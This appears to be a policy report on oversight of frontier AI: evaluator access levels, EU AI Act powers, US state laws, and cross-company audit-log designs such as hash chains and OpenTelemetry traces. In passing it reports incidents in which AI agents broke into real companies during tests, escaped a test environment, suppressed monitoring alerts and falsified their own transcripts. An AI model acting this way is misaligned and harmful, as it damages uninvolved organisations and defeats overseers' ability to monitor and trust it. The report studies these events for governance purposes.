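AISI made mistakes of its own. It named some systems as out of scope but didn't tell the agents how they were allowed to use the open internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause of the incident. It also took six days after detecting the incident to tell OpenAI. The delay did little damage because AISI had already stopped the tests, but another evaluator could have been running the same models with a similar setup.

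AISI built the environment, kept the logs, watched the alarms and wrote the report without a contractor, so it was clear who was responsible. The drawback is that OpenAI has to rely on AISI to know what GPT-5.6 Sol did.

### What each level of access lets an evaluator establish

In 2024, the US think tank IAPS recommended in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that outside evaluators get "sufficient access, independence, expertise, and resources". How much access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator wants to find out, such as whether the model behind the loan agent treats applicants differently because of their nationality.

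With **queries only**, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer does. It could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the surname and compare the refusals. This would show whether the model treats the two groups of applicants differently, but not why. Rare faults take many requests to find. If a fault appears once in 10,000 requests, the evaluator needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

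Reasoning traces may show the cause of discrimination, though a trace with no sign of it doesn't rule it out. An evaluator usually needs special permission to read them in full, because the largest developers give ordinary customers only summaries.

An evaluator may also need the **safeguards switched off** to measure what the model can do, as in OpenAI's ExploitGym test. Developers can remove some safeguards and keep others. In the Irregular tests, Anthropic turned off its classifiers but kept the model's safety training, so the model could still have refused tasks it was able to do. A "helpful-only" version, without that training, would be much less likely to do so.

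Other tests need the safeguards left on because they check whether the safeguards work. In a continuing collaboration with OpenAI, AISI tries to defeat the company's protections against biological misuse.

Outside evaluators can learn about the developer from its internal documents. Training records could show whether the developer penalised the model for revealing bad behaviour in its traces, and incident records could show whether a warning reached the right people. Prompting the model would not have revealed that OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board in late May.

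The most extensive access is to the model's **weights**, the numbers that determine how it responds. An evaluator with the weights can run the model on its own machines, examine its internal workings and retrain it to see how easily its safety training can be undone. The main risk is theft, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Access to the weights also changes who has the logs. A developer can keep a copy of queries sent to its servers, but an evaluator that runs the model itself may have the only record. Some evaluators prefer running the model themselves because a developer that sees the test questions could train its next model on them. After the Irregular tests, though, developers have good reason to watch more closely. As a compromise, the developer could receive alerts about outside network connections but not the questions or transcripts.

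### Restrictions on what evaluators publish

Irregular says it published its post after "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. It also chose to focus on its own environments. This is normal for a contractor that depends on a few large customers, but it meant that the company with the widest view published late and said little, naming no developers and giving no total number of incidents.

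The effect was clearest with Google. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. In early August, its spokesperson said there were "no current open issues" but, The Record reports, declined to say whether this meant misconfigurations or incidents not yet public. Google said nothing publicly until September, when the Wall Street Journal reported the breaches. It had thought an announcement unnecessary because its models had done no damage, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report that draws on the Guardian. In a statement quoted by TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google said the model had stopped in all three cases.

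Google's reason is somewhat convincing if the affected companies already know. But other evaluators could have used an early account to check their own environments, and outsiders could not test the claim that there was no damage.

Confidentiality clauses and prior review can keep sensitive information, such as a victim's passwords, out of published transcripts. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. But if a clause is too broad, the developer can also remove facts that merely embarrass it, as OpenAI could in METR's work on the July breach.

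One partial remedy is to publish the restrictions along with the findings. Before that review, OpenAI (2026) said that METR and Redwood Research would disclose the terms and scope of their engagement. Readers could then see which questions the investigators had not been allowed to pursue. Irregular's customers could also disclose the terms and scope of their contractors' work without revealing any test questions.

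### Protection for good-faith testing

Researchers have to try to get round a model's safeguards to test them, but terms of service commonly forbid this. If a researcher has no agreement with the developer, a developer that dislikes the results can close the researcher's account and may threaten to sue. Some researchers will therefore avoid the most sensitive questions.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research or suspend accounts for it. The promise about accounts matters more from day to day, since a suspension ends the research immediately. Developers worry that people who want to misuse a model will claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register beforehand, or to report flaws privately before publishing, would reduce that risk.

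Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy protects work designed to avoid harm, but it doesn't prevent a private company from suing.

The Irregular tests showed that all such promises are limited, because a developer can waive only its own claims. The companies that the models broke into had never agreed to take part, and The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. Wider legal protection should therefore cover only testers who contained the test properly and kept logs that would let a victim find out what happened.

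### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator has access inside a developer that continues beyond a single test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would match the commitment.

These pledges did not appoint any evaluators. Their value will depend on who chooses the evaluators, which records the evaluators can open without asking, and whether they can publish findings the developer dislikes. Someone with access to OpenAI's incident records on 27 June could have questioned the decision to let the ExploitGym test continue. But if that person could report only to OpenAI's management, Hugging Face would have been no better informed.

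An evaluator embedded at Anthropic would need access to records of contractors' tests as well as the company's own. An agreement that covers only systems Anthropic runs could exclude the network logs from a contractor's test environment, such as Irregular's.

Two existing arrangements come fairly close to having an embedded evaluator. In July, Anthropic said it was discussing with METR a review of Anthropic's three incidents, in which METR would get all the transcripts and be able to query the relevant models. The review was still being planned at the end of August. AISI works continuously on OpenAI's safeguards, but this work covers protections against misuse, not how OpenAI supervises its own agents. Neither arrangement shows that an embedded evaluator has started work at either company.

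### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies published voluntary advice on incidents during training and testing, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for the advanced AI systems it covers. Its ten practices would ask an organisation running a test to do the following, among other things:

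- restrict the agents' network access, where possible to a list of approved addresses, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, a checkpoint where the operator can inspect it
- tell the agents what is in and out of scope
- monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors and logs
- set rules for shutting agents down, including when monitoring fails or someone tampers with it
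- keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct the agents' actions and reasoning
- check that monitoring and containment work before restarting
- notify affected parties, and share timelines and transcripts with the people handling the incident there

The later items come from two summaries, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The shutdown rule is close to recommending that systems fail closed. The agencies also ask companies to voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, to tell the public as early as feasible.

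A gateway with a list of approved addresses would probably have prevented the Irregular breaches, because the real companies would not have been on the list. Such a gateway would be less suitable for AISI's tests, which gave agents open internet access for realism. Irregular likewise considers controlled internet access essential to some tests, because real attackers use the internet. A monitored gateway without a strict list would at least have given Irregular's staff a chance to see the first outside connection.

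The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the operator's controls. Their examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error, so a company would have a weak case if it argued that Claude's actions don't qualify because the test had told it to attack a target.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticizes the document because its main audience does not include the companies that an agent attacks. He advises potential victims to keep their own audit logs long enough to investigate a late warning. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject, but the advice is sound, because a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left from April when Anthropic called in late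 July.

The practices mainly address "organizations training or evaluating" agents. In the Irregular tests, both the developer and the contractor fit that description, so each could have assumed that the other was watching the network or calling the victims. The National Law Review's summary of all ten practices includes no division of duties between developer and contractor. It recommends sharing lessons with evaluation providers and recommends that companies review the notice and cooperation terms in their contracts.

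NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying responsibilities "across model developers, deployers, and users" as future work but doesn't mention evaluators there. At the workshop, held in May before any of these breaches became public, participants called for stronger contract terms on incident notice and vendors' duties, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. For now, a developer and its contractor have to agree between themselves who watches the gateway, who can stop a test and who contacts a company that the model has attacked.

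## What regulators and auditors may inspect at frontier developers

Outside evaluators who work by invitation see only what the developer agrees to show them, but regulators can demand more, at least in the European Union. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models that withhold information or refuse access for an evaluation. US states have relied more on requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

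### What model providers must document and report

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to prepare documents for authorities that describe how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office can request these documents, and national authorities can have the AI Office request information on their behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

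The other set is for firms that build products on the model, such as the software firm in the loan example. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires it to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and help them meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum contents, starting with a general description of the model. The developer can still protect its trade secrets. If it knows that its model often misreads payment tables, the software firm should be able to learn this from the documents, but they won't contain reasoning traces.

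Providers that release a model's weights and other technical details under an open-source licence do not have to produce either set of documents, unless the model has "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk if the model's training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Article 55 adds four duties for these models. As set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider must:

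- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

The Commission has published a reporting template for serious incidents, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

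A software firm that gets poor documentation can complain to the Commission through a channel that opened in July (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). The firm must identify itself and explain the alleged breach. The Commission handles complaints confidentially, but a small firm may still hesitate to accuse a developer it depends on. The bank can't use this channel because it didn't build the agent. The channel covers only breaches by model providers, so it also doesn't help when a cloud host refuses to hand over request logs.

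### From a request for documents to the model's weights

The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission describes as its "first tool of choice". The Commission says it may use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. That could include an incident timeline, a record of who saw an alert, or a contract with a testing company. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

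Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through an API, source code or "further appropriate technical means and tools".

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what this can include:

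- the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

The Commission must specify the access it wants and a time limit, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. The provider may not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Article 92's wording is broad, and the Commission could not test how easily someone might retrain a model to remove its safeguards if it could only send prompts. A developer could still argue that the regulation goes further than Article 92, which never mentions weights.

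The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's own access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but the developer also loses its record of what the inspectors did. If an agent attacked a real company during a Commission test, as one did in the Irregular tests, investigators would depend on the Commission's records. A sensible order would leave alarms on outside network connections running, because they needn't reveal the questions.

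The Commission may appoint independent experts to run an evaluation, but must first consider whether they share owners, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. Irregular, which has worked for four of the largest developers, would have difficulty passing this check. The Commission would also need to consider METR's use of free API credits from OpenAI in the Hugging Face inquiry. Under the regulation, such ties don't automatically disqualify an expert. If they did, the Commission might find few experts with relevant experience.

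Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider that refuses information or access, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

These powers work only if the records still exist. Articles 91 and 92 set no minimum retention period for transcripts of a developer's tests. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and longer if it has taken steps to investigate. A developer could delete its raw transcripts long before that period ends.

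### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of this detail. It is voluntary, but providers can rely on it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Providers that don't sign must show this in another adequate way. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign.

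Signatories to that chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched properly and found no suitable evaluator.

After release, signatories also agree to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access for monitoring. This covers the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, their reasoning traces. Signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings, which is close to the safe harbour that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed. But a developer could claim that two evaluators were adequate, and access to marketed versions wouldn't let anyone test a research model that never goes on sale.

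The Code also sets deadlines for an initial incident report, which run from when the signatory learns that its model was involved. They range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories keep incident records for at least five years, and documents on the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release. These rules would preserve a developer's account of an evaluation, but they don't clearly cover every transcript behind it. Raw records can reveal incidents, as they did when OpenAI searched records of agents' work and found the Medicare breach.

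### The first months of enforcement

The Commission knew about the summer's incidents before it could fine anyone. On 31 July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. If so, the Commission found out before one of the organisations whose systems Claude had broken into, which Anthropic was still trying to reach when it published its account.

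The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

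Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and the word "simple" may have legal consequences. Mondaq explains that for AI systems under the AI Office's direct supervision, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. For models, Article 101 also allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91, so a provider that ignored one because of its title would be taking a considerable risk.

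In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents their agents had caused. Virkkunen had convened the Act's scientific panel on 9 October, and the requests followed its advice, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The article describes requests for information, which come before any proceedings for a fine, although its headline calls this an investigation.

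In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still covering the questioning of the two companies, and it also reported that the AI Office had briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement. These accounts describe requests for information. Access to a model under Article 92 would be a further step, and would reveal more if a developer's answers about its monitoring were wrong.

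### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. Both mainly target the largest developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers of similarly powerful models |
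| What they must keep or show | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, incident reports, and regular summaries of risks from internal use; unredacted versions kept for five years | Published safety plans and incident reports |
| Who receives it | The public and the California Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
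| Maximum penalty for failing to report or making false statements | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 provides for documents and reports but doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services anything like the Commission's right to examine a model's weights. Its maximum penalty for one missing report is small for a company with billions in revenue. The attorney general can use other laws, as the suit against OpenAI shows.

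Illinois's SB 315 would add annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who returns every year could check whether a developer had fixed last year's problems, which a single report to the state may not reveal. But the audits' usefulness depends largely on whether the auditor can choose which internal records to examine. An audit confined to the published safety plan would have missed OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue.

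As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. The main sanction for withholding evidence would therefore be losing the certificate. The legal defence would give developers a reason to open their records, but the private bodies might compete for their business by asking for less evidence.

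AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on independence, and letting the public report auditors' misconduct. The bill wouldn't itself require developers to agree to an audit.

SB 53 is unusual in requiring developers to report some events before anyone is harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares its definition of a "critical safety incident" with the EU's "serious incident", which requires actual harm or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Three of SB 53's four kinds of incident also require death, injury or other harm. The fourth does not, and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. RAISE adopts the same definition.

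The clause excludes evaluations designed to bring out this behaviour, so the tests in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors wouldn't count. OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts is a closer match. California's power to require a report would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the behaviour increased the risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, "catastrophic" refers to events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A company could reasonably conclude that a few suppressed alerts were far below that level.

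This is a high threshold for a near-miss rule. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. A lower threshold would produce more reports of harmless faults, but it would let a regulator see that several developers had the same weakness before that weakness caused damage.

### Models that stay inside the developer

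Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* argues that Article 55 may not cover that model, because the article's duties apply once a model is on the market.

The Act's text gives this argument considerable support, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) also points to a separate exemption for models developed and used solely for scientific research. On this reading, the duties don't apply to a model that is never put on the market, however capable it becomes.

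The opposing argument starts with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so some duties begin before release. But both provisions may apply only to models that the provider intends to sell. An assessment of how OpenAI developed a commercial model wouldn't necessarily cover a separate research model.

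A developer can also put a model on the market in the legal sense without selling it separately. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* cites Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own AI system and sells that system or puts it into service. "Putting into service" includes the developer's own use in the EU, so the duties might apply if a developer's European staff used an unreleased model to write code for its products.

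The same recital excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer whose agents write most of its product code would struggle to argue that those agents are inessential. A cybersecurity test on computers in the United States is much harder to bring within this rule.

Punto Informatico quotes a Commission official who offered a third reading. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This reading would cover the incidents that matter most to outsiders. However, it is difficult to support from the definition, which depends on whether the provider put the model on the market and doesn't mention escape. Punto Informatico notes that this broad interpretation could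 lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

The Commission has a safer argument against OpenAI itself, because the other agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to it, and OpenAI could hardly give a full account of that model's part in the attack without describing the agents it worked with. The Commission would find it harder to make this argument against a developer that used only unreleased models. Lawmakers would have to extend incident reporting to internal models to close that gap properly.

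SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not the developer sells it. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. The developer writes both documents, so the state still depends on what the developer has noticed and chosen to include.

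### Records held by a cloud host or contractor

The Commission's powers over models apply to the provider. Articles 91 and 92 require the provider or its representative to supply the information the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows fines only for providers. None of the three articles mentions cloud hosts or testing contractors.

Suppose the Commission wants to know how often European customers used an OpenAI model on Azure to attempt cyberattacks. Microsoft holds the prompts and says OpenAI can't see them, so OpenAI could truthfully answer that it has no such records. Microsoft also provides its own models, but a request about those wouldn't obviously cover its hosting of OpenAI's models. A similar problem arises with contractors such as Irregular, which held the logs from its own test environments.

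The duties may still reach these records, on the argument that a provider can't avoid them by outsourcing. The Commission can request access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, and the provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A contract that barred the host from cooperating would be such a constraint. Article 55 also makes the provider responsible for protecting the model's physical infrastructure, which often belongs to someone else. On this view, the provider must secure the necessary access in its contracts, much as a bank does under DORA.

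This is convincing for access to the model, because the implementing regulation explicitly mentions hosting infrastructure. It is less convincing for old logs, because Article 91 requires the provider to supply information but doesn't clearly require it to make other companies keep information. If Irregular had deleted its network logs before the Commission asked for them, the Commission would have to show that OpenAI was negligent in not arranging to have them kept. That would be easier to show after this summer, since every developer now knows that a contractor may hold the only record of what an agent did on the network.

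General investigative powers can fill part of the gap. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI weeks after 15 states told the company to preserve its documents. Attorneys general can often subpoena third parties too, so a state could in principle seek records directly from a host or contractor. The demand to preserve documents may matter more, because investigators can send it before they know which records they need. But investigators usually use both tools after an incident is public, when a log with a 30-day limit may already be gone.

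### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves with internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

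The Accord could still broaden oversight. Meta signed it after declining to sign the EU's Code, so it has now accepted the idea of an outside auditor. An audit of a company's internal controls also needn't be limited to models on the market, so it could cover research models like the one in the Hugging Face breach, provided the company lets the auditor see them.

A company can refuse its auditor a document without facing anything like the fines in Article 101. If it also chooses and pays the auditor, it can hire a more accommodating one the following year. California's attorney general could use a broken public promise as evidence of deception, but he would first need to learn that the company had broken it. In his case against OpenAI, he already challenges the company's statements about safety.

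At OpenAI, an auditor could start with the internal agents that were able to disable monitoring, asking for the records of each case and checking whether the alerts now reach a person. It is unclear from the published outline of the Accord whether the auditor could tell a regulator or the public what those records showed.

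## Technical designs for records that cross company boundaries

Each company files the refused loan under its own identifier. Unless the companies agreed on shared identifiers beforehand, even an auditor who could open all their files would struggle to show that the records concern the same event. Engineers have designs for linking such records, and for making a log harder to alter and its gaps easier to notice.

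### A history of the system

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one chronological log for the whole life of a system built on a language model. Software writes some entries automatically, and people write the others to record decisions that companies often leave in emails and committee minutes.

| Stage | Some of the event types | What an entry might record about the loan agent |
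|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | FineTuneStart, Evaluation, CheckpointSaved | Test results for the version on sale |
| Deployment | DeploymentCompleted, RolloutChanged, ServingConfigChanged | The software firm rewrote the standing instructions on 3 March |
| Operation | InferenceRequestMetadata, GuardrailTriggered, IncidentOpened | The agent handled a request at 10:42 |
| Human decisions | Approval, RiskWaiver, Attestation | The bank's risk committee approved the agent for loans up to €10,000 |

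The last row alone could settle the complaint. The applicant asked for €15,000, so under this approval the bank should not have used the agent for her, which nobody could learn from the prompt.

Every entry has the same core fields: an event ID, the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the event type, free-form details, and identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment. An industry can add its own rules. A profile for high-risk systems might require an Approval entry before any DeploymentCompleted entry, so software could flag an agent that went live without permission.

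The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing tools send events. The store layer adds these events to a log that nobody is supposed to edit. In the use layer, auditors search the log, check that it is intact and export the part they need. The system can log those exports too.

For companies that won't share their logs, Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers. The cloud host could give the bank a digitally signed reference to a record, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version. In a dispute, an auditor could get the record from the host and check that it was the one the host had pointed to. But a pointer doesn't oblige the host to keep the record, and if the host deleted it after 30 days, the auditor couldn't retrieve it.

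Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small open-source Python library to show that the idea is practical. It connects to a common tool for training models and a common framework for web services, and managers can enter approvals from the command line. For each request to a running model, it records the response time and hashes (short codes calculated from the text), with an optional preview of the text. The researchers describe the overhead as modest but publish no measurements of speed, storage or cost, and they leave field trials with auditors for later research. The library writes to a single file. Signed pointers and a ledger shared by several companies, the features that matter most for a supply chain, exist only in the proposed design and are untested.

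The core fields also lack an identifier for each task. An auditor could learn which model and instructions were in use when the agent refused the loan, but couldn't match the software firm's copy of the prompt to the host's. The free-form details could hold one, and telemetry engineers already have a standard identifier for this.

### One identifier from the bank to the host

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for logs and traces. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation such as a model call. All spans from the same task share a trace identifier, and each span also names its parent, the operation that started it. If the bank starts the loan agent from its own loan system, the identifier travels like this:

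1. The bank's system creates a random trace identifier and a span for the assessment. It sends both to the software firm in a standard web header called Trace Context.
2. The software firm's product records its own spans under the same trace identifier, one for each model call and tool call, and links them back to the bank's span.
3. The product passes the identifier on to the cloud host with the prompt. If the host supports this, it records its work under that identifier too.
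4. The host returns the answer with a response identifier, which the product adds to its span.

An investigator can then search all three companies' logs for one string. The parent links also show the order of events, which helps when the companies' clocks are out of sync. Rao and colleagues note that communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a distributed system at the same instant.

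The third step is the most likely to fail. A host can ignore the header, and the conventions for model calls describe the call as observed from the customer's software. If the step fails, the response identifier is the best remaining link, provided the host still has a record filed under it.

Here is a shortened record of one model call, as the software firm might store it if Amazon Bedrock were the host. The requirement levels come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as of April 2026.

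| Field | Value | Requirement level |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | 7c1e0b94d2f34a6e8b5d1f02c9a7e361 | Part of every span |
| Parent span | a41f06c2e9b37d58 | Part of every span that has a parent |
| gen_ai.operation.name | chat | Required |
| gen_ai.provider.name | aws.bedrock | Required |
| gen_ai.request.model | loan-model-4 | Required if available |
| gen_ai.response.id | resp-8841 | Recommended |
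| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | 3912 | Recommended |
| gen_ai.system_instructions | (empty) | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.input.messages | (empty) | Opt-in |
| gen_ai.output.messages | (empty) | Opt-in |

The last three fields would hold the software firm's instructions, the applicant's data and the recommendation. They are empty because OpenTelemetry's guidance is that tools should not capture this content by default, since it is often sensitive and large. Tool call arguments and results are also opt-in, so by default the log would show that the agent ran a salary check but not what salary it found. The token count (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes) gives only a limited clue to the missing content. If applications like hers normally need 5,000 tokens, 3,912 might mean that a payslip was missing.

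A firm that turns on content capture can write the content into the span, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for uses such as testing before release. It can instead store the content elsewhere, under stricter access rules, and put a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends this second method for live systems with sensitive data, and it is the right one for loans. But the April text still listed a common format for those references as future work, so a bank's tools might not be able to follow a software firm's references.

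OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and as of 21 August they had no official release and were still marked "Development", according to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. The tools that apply them also vary in maturity. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, calls the one for OpenAI's software the most mature and says that community libraries cover Anthropic and Bedrock. A contract that required only "OpenTelemetry logs" would therefore leave much unspecified. The bank should name the version, the opt-in fields it wants and the retention period, which the conventions don't set.

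A trace identifier is assigned to a task, so it doesn't show which agent did the work or for whom. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on Kubernetes (software that manages programs across many servers), recommends sending a user identifier and an agent identifier with the trace, in a second header called Baggage. Any company on the route can read or change that header, so the identifiers are unverified. A signed credential would be better evidence. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to extend OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting programs access, to cover agents, but they found that agent identifiers were not yet standardised.

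Identifiers also carry a privacy risk. A random agent number reveals nothing by itself, but Rao and colleagues relay a warning that timestamps and details of the agent's activity could let a third party work out who the user was. For example, only one person in a small town may have applied for €15,000 at 10:42.

### A log that shows changes

Shared identifiers help an investigator find the records but don't show whether someone has edited them since. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, H, which turns a text of any length into a short code. Each entry's code depends on the entry and on the code before it:

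h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, and || joins them end to end. Ojewale and colleagues' library uses SHA-256, a standard hash function for which nobody has found two inputs with the same output.

This toy function is easier to check by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the new record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The chain starts from 1.

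| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash if entry 2 becomes 2,150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credit score: 640 | 647 | 647 |
| 2 | Monthly salary in euros: 3,150 | 700 | 697 |
| 3 | Recommendation: 2 (refuse) | 914 | 893 |

If an engineer at the software firm lowers the salary to 2,150 to make the refusal look justified, an auditor who recalculates the chain will get 697 for the second entry. The log has 700, so the auditor knows something is wrong. If the engineer also replaces 700 with 697, the third entry fails the check.

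An engineer who controls the whole file can also recalculate every hash to the end. The log then contains 647, 697 and 893, and it passes the check. To prevent this, the software firm has to give the latest hash to another party as the log grows. If the bank already holds 914, the altered log can't match it. With a real hash function, the bank can't work backwards from the hash to the applicant's salary, so sharing it reveals almost nothing.

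The lodged hash also reveals whether a log has been shortened. If the engineer deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, so only a hash lodged elsewhere reveals the loss. Ojewale and colleagues therefore overstate what recalculating the chain can show when they say it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log. Their design includes an option to anchor the log with an outside timestamping service, which would fix this. If a firm lodges one hash every midnight, its staff still have up to a day to rewrite the newest entries.

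None of this can reveal an event that the product never logged. If the product doesn't record the salary check, the recommendation becomes the second entry and the chain is still valid. Microsoft's Copilot records with missing file names would have passed a hash check, and so would the log from which OpenAI lost several months of administrative events. A chain would also have preserved the false entries that agents put in their own transcripts before the Hugging Face breach.

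### Counting the calls on both sides

Comparing two records that different parties made independently can reveal unlogged events. If the cloud host counts 1,000 model calls from the software firm's account on one day and the firm's own log contains 987, at least 13 calls are missing from the log.

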